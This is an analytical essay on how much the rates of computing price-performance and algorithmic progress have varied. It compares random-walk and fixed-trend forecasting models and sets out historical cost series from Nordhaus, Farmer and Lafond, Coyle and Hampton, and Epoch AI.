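# How Much the Rates of Hardware and Algorithmic Progress Fluctuate

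## What a doubling every two years means and how departures from it are measured

Computers have grown faster and cheaper for more than half a century, and algorithms have improved too. Both kinds of progress are roughly exponential, meaning that the quantity being measured grows by about the same factor in equal periods of time. The doubling time, T, is how long the quantity takes to double. With a doubling time of two years, a quantity that starts at 1 reaches 2 after two years, 4 after four and 32 after ten. In general, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. A doubling time of two years is equivalent to growth of 41% a year.

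On an ordinary chart, the latest values of a series that doubles every two years dwarf all the earlier ones. Analysts therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances up the axis represent multiplication by equal factors (from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100). Exponential growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line, which is steeper when growth is faster. A value 50% above the trend line sits the same distance above it in 1975 as in 2025, so departures from the trend are easy to compare across decades.

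### Moore's law, price-performance and algorithmic progress

Gordon Moore, then head of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew the best-known line of this kind in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). It tracks the number of components on a chip at which each component costs least. Adding components spreads the chip's cost over more of them but also makes the chip more likely to be faulty, so at any time there is a cheapest number. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965. It had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year", and he projected 65,000 for 1975, though he called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain". According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the line was based on five points from 1959 to 1964, and in 1975 Moore slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. That change reduces ten years of growth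 from 1,024-fold to 32-fold.

The slower version became Moore's law. *What is Moore's Law?* (2023), an article on Our World in Data, a website of long-run statistics, describes it as an observed trend, not a law of nature. The trend has held up well on average. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives 2,308 transistors for the average microprocessor of 1971 and 58.2 billion for that of 2021, which implies a doubling time of 2.03 years. But an average over fifty years can hide large departures from the trend. If the 2021 figure had been a third as large, the doubling time would still have been 2.17 years.

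Transistor counts are also a poor guide to what a buyer of computing gets. The essay *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that the speed of ordinary processors kept pace with transistor counts until about 2005 and then fell behind. Price-performance, the computing power that a dollar buys after adjusting for inflation, is a better guide. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides the peak speed of a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip used heavily in AI development, by its price in 2024 dollars. It measures speed in floating-point operations, or basic calculations, per second (FLOP/s). The measure leaves out the cost of electricity, cooling and buildings, and few programs reach the theoretical peak.

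Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, instead divides the total performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by the total amount buyers spent on them. The two methods can give different results for the same year, because a cost-effective new chip immediately raises the best price-performance on offer but raises the average only as buyers switch to it.

Algorithmic progress means that better methods reach a fixed level of performance with less computation. Epoch AI gives the example of the switch from older neural networks to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Halving the computation needed doubles algorithmic efficiency, so halving times for algorithms can be compared directly with doubling times for hardware.

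AI forecasters extrapolate these rates because computation is a critical input to AI systems and is easier to measure than most others. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which *Transformative AI and Compute* analyzes, estimates when someone could afford to train an AI system able to transform the economy. It multiplies the computation a dollar buys by the dollars a developer would spend and the gain from better algorithms. Cotra assumed that price-performance doubles every 2.5 years and that the computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years, with both trends eventually levelling off. Because these factors multiply, their doublings per year add. Hardware contributes 0.4 doublings a year and algorithms 0.33 to 0.5, so before any levelling off, a fixed budget buys twice as much effective compute (computation multiplied by the algorithmic gain) every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Epoch AI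 also built an interactive forecasting model that extrapolates the same inputs.

### What "a factor of 1.5 to 3" can mean

Forecasts of hardware and algorithmic progress usually assume smooth rates. One hypothesis is that a trend of doubling every two years fluctuates by factors of roughly 1.5 to 3. This could mean three different things, and a history of progress that fits one meaning can fall well outside the range implied by another.

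The claim may be about growth over two years. If so, the quantity would grow only 1.5-fold in some two-year periods and threefold in others, compared with twofold on trend. Growth by a factor of F over two years means yearly growth of √F − 1 and a doubling time of 2 × ln 2 / ln F years. A factor of 1.5 gives yearly growth of 22% and a doubling time of 3.4 years, while a factor of 3 gives 73% and 1.26 years.

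The claim may instead concern the level. To measure the deviation from trend, an analyst fits an exponential to the record and divides each measured value by the fitted value at the same date. A deviation of R corresponds to 2 × log₂R years of growth on the trend, so a value 1.5 times the fitted value has arrived 1.2 years early, and one three times the fitted value 3.2 years early. Values below the trend by the same factors are late by the same number of years.

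AI Impacts is a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by converting each new value into years of progress at the previous rate and subtracting the years that actually passed. The researchers calculate the previous rate from earlier data alone, which is sensible because a line fitted to the whole record would bend towards the departures being measured. They report a jump only if it is worth at least ten years. On a trend that doubles every two years, that means a value 32 times higher than expected, so a threefold deviation would be far too small to include.

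In the boldest version, the doubling time itself would be three to six years in slow periods and eight to sixteen months in fast ones. Changes of this size have a precedent. *What Next?*, a paper on research goals for information technology, puts the doubling time of performance per price at seven years before transistors (1890 to 1960) and at 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985. The doubling time fell by a factor of three, but the growth factor over two years rose only from 1.2 to 1.8, a ratio of 1.5. The same history therefore falls at the top or the bottom of the range, depending on which quantity one compares.

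The table converts between measures of rate. Its last column gives the drift, the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of the quantity. Unsteadiness is usually measured by volatility, the standard deviation of these yearly changes around the drift.

| Case | Two-year factor | Growth per year | Doubling time | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time 3 times longer | 1.26 | 12% | 6.0 years | 0.12 |
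| Two-year growth of 1.5 | 1.50 | 22% | 3.4 years | 0.20 |
| Doubling time 1.5 times longer | 1.59 | 26% | 3.0 years | 0.23 |
| Trend | 2.00 | 41% | 2.0 years | 0.35 |
| Doubling time 1.5 times shorter | 2.83 | 68% | 1.33 years | 0.52 |
| Two-year growth of 3 | 3.00 | 73% | 1.26 years | 0.55 |
| Doubling time 3 times shorter | 8.00 | 183% | 0.67 years | 1.04 |

The claim that two-year growth falls between 1.5-fold and threefold is thus fairly modest. That range corresponds to doubling times from 1.6 times shorter to 1.7 times longer than two years. If the doubling time can be up to three times shorter or longer, two-year growth ranges from eightfold down to 1.26-fold.

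A single slow or fast period also moves the level only modestly away from the trend. A series that starts on the trend and grows 1.5-fold in two years ends at three quarters of the trend value, about ten months behind. If it triples instead, it ends at 1.5 times the trend value. At that rate, it would take 5.4 years to reach three times the trend value, while a series growing 1.5-fold every two years would take 7.6 years to fall to a third of it. Large deviations in level therefore require either a very large jump or sustained departures in the same direction.

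The size of a departure also depends on the length of the period measured. According to Epoch AI, the AI chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and those bought in 2025 offered 91% more than those bought in 2024. These yearly rates differ by a factor of four, but over the two years performance per dollar grew 2.35-fold, which is close to a doubling.

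### Telling measurement error, fluctuation and a change of rate apart

The discussion so far has assumed that the measured values are accurate. In practice, a departure in the data may not reflect a real departure in the technology, and a real departure may or may not last. In an invented example, a chip line's performance per dollar is 100 in year 0 and at first doubles every two years.

| Year | Old trend | Actual value | Measured value | Measured growth over two years | Measured value / old trend |
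|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – | 1.00 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 600 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 4,800 | 4,800 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 6,400 | 7,200 | 7,200 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| 14 | 12,800 | 10,800 | 10,800 | 1.50 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 25,600 | 16,200 | 16,200 | 1.50 | 0.63 |

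Suppose performance doubles every two years, but the measurement for year 4 is 50% too high. The data will show threefold growth from year 2 to year 4 and 1.33-fold growth from year 4 to year 6, even though the true rate never changed. A single error distorts two growth figures in opposite directions, which makes the series look more volatile than it is.

In year 8 a real improvement in design lifts the series to 1.5 times the trend. Growth then returns to a doubling every two years, so the series runs parallel to the old trend line at a higher level. If every shock is permanent like this, the series is a random walk with drift. Other real fluctuations fade, for instance when a product comes out early and its successor keeps to the original schedule. From year 10 the growth rate itself is lower. The chips now improve 1.5-fold every two years, so their ratio to the old trend falls by a quarter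 every two years and does not recover.

The error in year 4 and the advance in year 8 look the same when they happen, and only the next value or an independent measurement can distinguish them. The slowdown is even harder to recognise at its start, because the series is above the old line in year 12 and growth of 1.5 could just as well mean that it is returning to that line after the jump in year 8. Researchers at AI Impacts handle this ambiguity with a rule of thumb. They keep the old trend after one surprising jump and start a new, faster one after two in a row.

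Statistics has a more formal tool in the local linear trend model, which Durbin (2004), in *Introduction to state space time series analysis*, sets out. Applied to logarithms, it consists of three equations:

- measured value = level + ε
- next level = level + slope + ξ
- next slope = slope + ζ

The error in year 4 is an ε, which affects only that observation. The new design in year 8 is a ξ, which permanently shifts the level. The slowdown is a ζ, which changes all later growth. If ξ and ζ are always zero, the model reduces to a straight line plus noise, which is what an analyst assumes when fitting a single exponential. Because ε also includes any real fluctuation that disappears before the next observation, an analyst cannot prove from the model alone that a value was wrong.

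Measurement problems can be as large as the hypothesised fluctuations. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, examined the Producer Price Index, the official American index, which tracks the prices of individual chip models over time. During the 2000s Intel, the dominant maker of microprocessors, largely stopped cutting a model's list price as it aged. New chips could enter the market at a much lower price for their performance, but an index that follows each model separately does not capture that gain. NBER's *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2015), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version, reports that from 2008 to 2013 the official index fell by 8% a year, while the economists' own index, which adjusts for performance, fell by 43% a year. These declines imply that performance per dollar grew by a factor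 of 1.2 or 3.1 every two years, so the choice of index alone can shift the result across the whole range from 1.5 to 3. However, *Measuring Moore's Law* also adjusts for quality, using detailed chip characteristics and both list and retail prices, and still finds that the fall in prices slowed markedly.

Studies of GPUs disagree by similar amounts. Epoch AI's review of earlier work on price-performance lists doubling times from 1.5 to 4.4 years. Some of that spread may reflect real differences in the rate of progress, since the studies cover different years and processors. But Bergal's 2019 analysis alone gives 4.4, 3.0 or 1.8 years, depending on the number format used for the calculations.

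Economists have formal tests for a lasting change of rate. In *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006) compared the average price change before and after every possible date and tested whether the largest difference exceeded what chance would produce. For microprocessors they found breaks in 1994 and 2001. Prices fell by about 30% a year before the first break, by 63% a year between the two, and more slowly after the second. They also separated production costs from markups (the margin of price over cost) and checked both against the pace at which the industry shrank its components. The faster price declines of the 1990s probably reflected faster technological progress, but the slowdown after 2001 apparently did not reflect slower progress. Because the rate of price decline can change without a change in the rate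 of technological progress, a forecast should specify which of the two it covers.

Tests of this kind need long records, which are rarely available for algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared progress before and after cutoff years from 2016 to 2020. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017, but at the other cutoffs the difference was usually marginal, and the paper calls the approach statistically under-powered. Epoch AI collected estimates of how much training efficiency improves in a year and found error bars from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. If the rate of algorithmic progress tripled or fell to a third, estimates this uncertain would probably not reveal it.

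## How random fluctuations add up over time

Tests for a change in rate need long records because a run of random shocks can look just like a real change. The length needed depends on whether the shocks fade or last, since lasting shocks can move a series far from its trend line even if the underlying rate stays the same.

### A fixed line and a random walk

Let y(t) be the natural logarithm of performance per dollar in year t, and μ the drift. A fixed line with temporary errors has the equation

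- y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

and a random walk with drift has the equation

- y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here e(t) and n(t) are random numbers that average zero and are independent from year to year. Adding up the yearly steps of the random walk gives y(t) = y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t), so its distance from the line y(0) + μt is the sum of all the shocks so far. The fixed line is the local linear trend model with only the measurement error ε, and the random walk is the same model with only the permanent shock ξ.

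The same data can lead to quite different forecasts depending on whether an analyst assumes a fixed trend or a random walk. Suppose performance per dollar starts at 1 and doubles every two years until year 9, but reaches 48 in year 10, when the trend value is 32. A straight line fitted to the logarithms by least squares is slightly steeper than the original trend and passes through 76 in year 12. The random walk forecast starts from 48 and adds the estimated drift, which is the average yearly change in the logarithm. This average depends only on the first and last values because all the others cancel, and it gives a forecast of 104 for year 12.

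If the analyst knows the drift, the typical forecast error around a fixed trend line is the same one year ahead as twenty years ahead. In a random walk, the variances of the shocks add up, so the typical error grows with the square root of the horizon.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used fixed trend lines to forecast the costs of 62 technologies. The cost of solar electricity had risen in the years before 2009, partly because materials had become more expensive, so the last observation lay above the trend line. Their forecast for the next year therefore fell sharply, back to the line. They considered starting from the last observation instead, but kept the fixed line because earlier researchers had stated their laws that way and because it gave more stable errors.

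Two years later, Farmer and Lafond (2015) switched to the random walk in *How predictable is technological progress?* They report that it forecasts more accurately on average, especially over short horizons. Statistical tests can tell the two models apart in principle, but most records of technology costs are too short for the tests to work.

### Forecast errors for 53 technologies

Most of Farmer and Lafond's data came from a Santa Fe Institute database of whatever cost series its compilers could find in the literature. Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 of 66 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. These include beer, solar panels and DNA sequencing, but most are chemicals, and only four are classed as hardware.

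They tested the random walk by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened. They did this for each technology from every possible year. For each forecast, they took the latest six annual costs, which give five yearly changes, and calculated the average and standard deviation of those changes. They then extended the average change up to 20 years ahead. Such a short window does not give the best forecasts, but it allowed them to make 6,391.

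A forecast of this kind misses for two reasons. New shocks arrive after the forecast date, and the estimated drift differs from the true one. If K is the volatility, the new shocks contribute a variance of K²τ after τ years. The average of m past changes has a variance of K²/m, and the resulting error in the drift repeats every year, which contributes K²τ²/m. Together:

- variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

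The error in the drift and the new shocks contribute equal variance when the forecast horizon is as long as the record. For a forecast ten years ahead, the error in the drift contributes twice as much variance as the new shocks if the record has five yearly changes, and about a quarter as much if it has 37. Having to estimate K also multiplies the expected squared error, measured relative to the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five changes and 1.06 for 37.

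Because the formula scales with K, Farmer and Lafond could divide each error by the volatility of its own technology and pool the results. The pooled errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but their mean square was about twice the predicted value. Yearly changes in cost were positively autocorrelated, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another. Annual averaging can produce this pattern by itself, since a price cut in December barely affects that year's average and mainly lowers the next year's.

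They therefore replaced n(t) with v(t) + θv(t − 1), where v(t) is a new shock and θ is the share of it that recurs in the following year's change. The formula becomes

- variance of the forecast error = K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

With θ = 0.63, the model matches the observed errors well across horizons from one to 20 years. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives a simpler version for long horizons and long records, which multiplies the original variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). For θ = 0.63, this factor is 1.9, so the typical error in the logarithm is 38% larger than without autocorrelation.

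The value of θ is uncertain. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it reproduces the size of the errors. When they estimated θ separately for each technology and averaged the results, they got only 0.25, and a model with that value failed their test of the error distribution. Lafond and colleagues still used an average of this kind, 0.23, in their time-based forecast for solar panels. A θ of 0.23 raises the typical error by 20%.

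### Deviations after two and ten years

A volatility of 0.3 is a reasonable round number for a technology that doubles every two years. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies which improve faster also fluctuate more. Their linear fit puts volatility at 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, which gives 0.28 for a drift of 0.35. But only five of the 53 technologies improve at a rate above 0.12, so the fit is based on little data at this speed.

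If we ignore autocorrelation and error in the drift, one standard deviation after two years is 0.3 × √2 = 0.42 in the logarithm, or a factor of 1.5. After ten years it is 0.3 × √10 = 0.95, or a factor of 2.6. About two thirds of outcomes fall within one standard deviation, so two-year growth would usually lie between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold, close to the hypothesised range of 1.5 to 3. Ten-year growth would usually lie between 12-fold and 83-fold, compared with 32-fold on trend. One standard deviation reaches a factor of 3 after about 13 years.

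The average rate becomes more predictable over longer periods, even though the level becomes less predictable. The same one-standard-deviation range corresponds to a doubling time of 1.2 to 5.2 years when measured over two years, but 1.6 to 2.8 years when measured over ten.

Farmer and Lafond's table includes computing series for transistors, hard disks and DRAM (a computer's working memory chips). Their drifts are negative because the series track costs. The table below shows the size of one standard deviation, calculated from the published values. The "simple" columns use K√τ, as in the example. The "full" columns use the formula with θ = 0.63 and the whole record for each series (37 yearly changes for transistors, 36 for DRAM and 19 for hard disks), but leave out the small correction for estimating K.

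| Series | Drift | Volatility | 2 years, simple | 10 years, simple | 2 years, full | 10 years, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| DRAM | −0.45 | 0.38 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 0.32 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 5.3 |

Transistors, DRAM and hard disks all improved faster than a doubling every two years, with costs halving every 1.2 to 1.5 years. Over two years the typical deviation is a factor of 1.4 to 1.9, whichever formula one uses. Over ten years the choice of formula matters much more, and the full formula may well overstate the deviations for computing. The θ values estimated from the three series themselves are 0.19 for transistors, 0.14 for DRAM and −0.15 for hard disks, and the negative value means that part of each shock reversed in the following year. Using these values instead of 0.63 gives ten-year factors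 of 2.7, 4.6 and 2.9 respectively. Estimates of θ from single series are unreliable, so the true factors could be higher or lower. For DRAM the factor exceeds 3 under all three calculations.

### Whether production explains the fluctuations

Some of these shocks might have a cause that a forecaster could observe. The volume of production is an obvious candidate. According to Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, unit cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles. The resulting curve is called an experience curve. If growing production is what makes costs fall, costs should fall unusually fast in years when cumulative production grows unusually fast, and a forecaster who knows production should make smaller errors.

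Lafond and colleagues tested this on 51 of the 53 technologies. They related the yearly changes to each other:

- change in log cost = ω × change in log cumulative production + shock

where ω measures how strongly costs respond. They then repeated the hindcasts and compared the results with those of the random walk, which uses only time. The production-based forecasts had the advantage of using the actual future production, which a real forecaster would not know. Even so they were only slightly better, mainly at the longest horizons, for which there were few tests. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

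The two methods perform so similarly because cumulative production is a running total, which one good or bad year changes little. Lafond and colleagues show that if production follows a random walk with drift g, the volatility of cumulative production is approximately the volatility of production times √tanh(g/2). When production grows by about 10% a year, cumulative production is less than a quarter as volatile as production. Cumulative production therefore tends to follow a fairly smooth exponential. If it grows at a constant logarithmic rate r, the equation above becomes the random walk with a drift of ωr, and the two methods give the same forecast.

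In the computing series, there is no sign that a forecaster could explain much of the fluctuation in costs by tracking production. Taking production into account lowers the unexplained volatility of transistor costs from 0.240 to 0.226 and that of DRAM costs from 0.383 to 0.380, but raises that of hard disk costs from 0.314 to 0.364. These comparisons are rough, partly because Lafond and colleagues had to estimate how much each industry had produced before its record began.

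The two methods give different forecasts when production stops growing exponentially. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if costs keep falling at a constant yearly rate. Wright's law gives $12 to $15, because solar installations cannot keep growing at their present pace for that long. Lafond and colleagues stress that the data establish a correlation between production and costs but do not settle whether production causes costs to fall.

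### How long a change of rate stays hidden

Permanent shocks also make it hard to notice when the underlying rate changes. Suppose an analyst knows that a quantity used to double every two years, with a volatility of 0.3, and it now triples every two years. Its drift has risen from 0.35 to 0.55, a difference of 0.203 before rounding. The average of N yearly changes has a standard error of 0.3/√N. The difference equals two standard errors when N = (2 × 0.3 / 0.203)² = 8.8, so the analyst needs about nine years of annual data. By then the quantity is about six times its value on the old trend.

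The answer depends on the assumptions. Each row of the next table changes one of them and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| Base case | 9 |
| Volatility of 0.24, as for transistors | 6 |
| Volatility of 0.38, as for DRAM | 14 |
| Growth slows to 1.5-fold every two years | 17 |
| Analyst estimates the old rate from 20 yearly changes | 16 |
| Shocks are autocorrelated, with θ = 0.63 | 16 |
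| Analyst wants an 80% chance of reaching two standard errors | 18 |

The last row matters because the expected difference only just reaches two standard errors after nine years, so chance would leave the measured difference below that threshold about half the time. Uncertainty about the old rate can be an even bigger obstacle. If the analyst has fewer than nine yearly changes from before the break, no amount of later data will bring the expected difference up to two standard errors.

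Collecting data more often does not help much either. The estimated drift of a random walk depends only on the first and last values, so monthly prices over three years say no more about it than annual prices over the same three years. (They do give a better estimate of the volatility.)

The wait would be much shorter if the shocks were temporary. If the values scattered around a fixed line and their yearly changes had the same standard deviation of 0.3, four annual values would put the new slope two standard errors from the old one. So when a straight line is fitted to a short stretch of a random walk, the usual standard errors are far too small, and ordinary runs of luck will look like accelerations and slowdowns.

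Very large changes are easier to detect. In 1994, the annual decline in microprocessor prices went from about 30% to 63%, a change of 0.64 in the drift. At a volatility of 0.3, that change would exceed two standard errors within a year, though a test that must also find the date of the break needs more data. A change between doubling and tripling every two years is less than a third as large, and usually can't be confirmed with less than a decade of data.

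### Structural breaks and other omissions

The random walk gives each technology a single drift and a single volatility for its whole history. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break and that their data contain several clear examples. They did not model these breaks, but argue that their tests account for them, because the errors they measured include the misses that occurred when a trend broke after a forecast date. On this view, breaks are too small or too rare to make forecasting useless.

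Two of Farmer and Lafond's findings suggest that drifts did not change often. Frequent changes should make forecast errors grow faster with the horizon than the formula predicts, but the errors did not do so over 20 years. Frequent changes should also make old data misleading, but forecasts became more accurate as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window from four yearly changes to 16, by about as much as expected if drifts were constant. However, undetected changes in drift might partly explain why they needed a θ of 0.63 when the individual series suggested 0.25. They say that the model with one θ for all technologies is probably misspecified.

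Their argument also applies better to technologies in general than to any particular one. Most of the series cover 20 years or less, which leaves little time for a break to occur. Farmer and Lafond also kept only technologies that had improved significantly, which may have excluded some whose progress stalled or reversed. They dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive.

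Later forecasts have had a mixed record. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that this method of calculating errors has worked well for renewable energy, with costs typically staying within the 95% range. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, made forecasts from various past years and compared them with 2019 costs. Statistical models came closer than experts, but every method underestimated progress in almost all six energy technologies. Meng and colleagues attribute this to structural change across the sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. These shared errors are a problem for models that treat technologies as independent, because errors in the same direction do not cancel out.

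Adding breaks to the model is risky when records are short. Nagy and colleagues tried a formula that let costs depend on both time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it from their comparison. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, 2024) describes several energy forecasts made unreliable by overfitting of this kind, selective use of data and ad hoc assumptions. A forecaster who accepts a break must also decide how much of the past to discard. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch costs, found signs of faster progress since 2010. Its main forecast therefore assumes that the mass launched into orbit will keep growing at the average rate since that year, with ten- and 30-year windows as alternatives.

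Real costs can also combine permanent and temporary shocks. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of solar and wind power into parts that behave differently. The price of solar panels follows a falling trend, and they forecast it with the random-walk methods. The cost of installing panels in a given country, relative to the world average, behaves more like the fixed line, except that deviations take time to fade. About 85% of a deviation remains after one year, and half remains after a little over four years.

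Splitting costs up can reveal a slowdown in advance. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen. These other costs therefore make up a growing share of the total, so the total must fall more and more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to reach $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off at about $35. A random walk fitted to the total cost alone would not predict this slowdown, because it would extend the past average rate of decline indefinitely.

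## How fast computing got cheaper in different periods

Records of the cost of computing go back to nineteenth-century adding machines, much further than most of the records behind the random walk, and are long enough to compare one decade with another. Researchers who have made this comparison report very different rates of decline, partly because they studied different years and partly because they priced different things.

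### What each series measures

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) collects prices and speeds for 253 devices, from early calculators to the personal computers of 2006. It measures speed relative to a person with pencil and paper, who needs seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. The cost of a computation includes running costs and a yearly charge for the machine, which Nordhaus calculates from 10% real interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use.

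No single test suits both an adding machine and a personal computer, so Nordhaus joined several end to end. He used addition speed up to the Second World War, then a formula that combines speed with memory and word length (the number of digits a machine handles at once), and benchmark programs for modern machines. Errors could build up at each join. As a check, the economist Ray Fair timed a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary Dell computer. He found it ran at 470 billion times manual speed, compared with 410 billion in the index. That 15% gap is negligible over an improvement of this size, so the joins have not distorted the overall trend, though they could still distort a single decade.

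AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares an early version of this work with other long series. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) tracked both MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) per dollar. Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) extended an existing MIPS series to 2014.

Other researchers price the processor alone. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, matched benchmark scores for central processing units (CPUs, the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software) to prices from 2000 to 2022. For GPUs they used data from Epoch AI. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) covers the cheapest GPU computing from about 2011 to 2017. It uses recommended launch prices with theoretical peak speeds, and test results with current prices from the benchmarking site Passmark. AI Impacts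 took the 95th percentile of each Passmark list of the 50 most cost-effective GPUs because the highest values appeared and disappeared in a way that suggested errors.

Epoch AI's spending-weighted series covers 24 AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025. Performance per dollar in the series grew an estimated 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

### Growth over two years in each period

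The published rates are not directly comparable, because "percent per year" has several meanings. If the price of computing halves in a year, the price has fallen by 50%, performance per dollar has grown by 100%, and the natural logarithm of the price has fallen by 0.69, which is reported as 69%. Nordhaus mostly uses natural logarithms. Coyle and Hampton use logarithms to base 10, in which a halving counts as 30%. They report that GPU computing became cheaper by about 8% a year after 2015, which on their scale means that performance per dollar grew by 21% a year.

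Confusing a yearly decline in cost with yearly growth in performance per dollar may explain one of the lowest rates cited. AI Impacts describes the 2001 version of Nordhaus's study as finding growth of less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, or less than 1.7-fold in two years. A 2002 version, *The Progress of Computing*, instead gives a 30% yearly decline in cost, which means performance per dollar grew 2.0-fold in two years. Nordhaus's 2007 decade rates imply that cost fell 29% a year from 1960 to 1980, so the 2.0-fold figure is probably right.

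The difference between ordinary and logarithmic rates matters more when prices fall faster. Issues in Science and Technology's *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age* reports that the decline in microprocessor prices in the American national accounts reached more than 90% a year in the mid-1990s. A 90% annual decline would multiply performance per dollar by 100 in two years if it is an ordinary percentage, but by about six if it is a change in the natural logarithm of price. The logarithmic reading is more likely, because the article's other rates match its totals exactly if they are logarithmic and the data run three years longer than the article states.

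The next table puts all the series on the same scale. The rows for the 2001 version of Nordhaus's study use the rates that AI Impacts reports.

| Series | What it prices | Period | Two-year factor | Within 1.5 to 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Whole computers | Before 1945 | 1.01 | Below |
| Nordhaus | Whole computers | 1945–55 | 2.46 | Yes |
| Nordhaus | Whole computers | 1955–65 | 2.34 | Yes |
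| Nordhaus | Whole computers | 1965–75 | 2.07 | Yes |
| Nordhaus | Whole computers | 1975–85 | 1.54 | Yes |
| Nordhaus | Whole computers | 1985–95 | 4.42 | Above |
| Nordhaus | Whole computers | 1995–2006 | 3.37 | Above |
| Nordhaus | Whole computers | 1945–2006 | 2.56 | Yes |
| Nordhaus, 2001 version | Whole computers | 1940–2001 | 2.40 | Yes |
| Nordhaus, 2001 version | Whole computers | 1960s and 1970s | Under 1.69 | Unclear |
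| Nordhaus, 2001 version | Whole computers | 1980–2001 | 3.24 | Above |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Computers, MIPS | 1940s to early 2000s | 2.28 | Yes |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Computers, FLOPS | 1940s to early 2000s | 1.82 | Yes |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | Computers, MIPS | 1940–2014 | 2.42 | Yes |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | Computers, MIPS | 2000–14 | 3.16 | Above |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2000–05 | 2.45 | Yes |
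| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2005–15 | 1.51 | Yes |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2015–22 | 1.07 | Below |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs | 2006–15 | 1.93 | Yes |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs | 2015–22 | 1.46 | Below |
| AI Impacts | Cheapest GPUs, launch price | About 2011–17 | 1.33–1.58 | Mostly below |
| AI Impacts | Cheapest GPUs, Passmark | About 2011–17 | 1.45 | Below |
| Epoch AI | AI chips, average purchase | 2023–25 | 2.22 | Yes |

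Every post-war average over 40 years or more lies between 1.8 and 2.6, well within the range. Averages over shorter periods often fall outside it. In Nordhaus's 2007 series, growth stays within the range for the first four decades after the war and exceeds it from 1985 to 2006. CPU growth falls to the lower edge of the range after 2005 and far below it after 2015. GPU growth is also close to the lower edge. Its 95% interval for 2015 to 2022 is 1.3 to 1.7, so it is unclear whether it has fallen below the range.

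### Why series disagree about the same years

Some of the variation in the table comes from differences between measures, not from changes over time. The next table compares measures over the same or nearly the same years.

| Measures compared | Years | Two-year factors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPS and FLOPS | 1940s to early 2000s | 2.28 and 1.82 | 1.3 |
| Nordhaus's index and a personal computer benchmark | 1992–2002 | 3.46 and 2.83 | 1.2 |
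| Nordhaus's index and the official computer price index | From 1990 to 2002 or 2004 | 3.16 and 1.43 | 2.2 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber's MIPS and Coyle and Hampton's CPUs | 2000–14 | 3.16 and 1.80 | 1.8 |
| GPUs and CPUs | 2005/06–15 | 1.93 and 1.51 | 1.3 |
| GPUs and CPUs | 2015–22 | 1.46 and 1.07 | 1.4 |
| All GPUs and the cheapest GPUs | 2011–17 | 1.76 and 1.45 | 1.2 |

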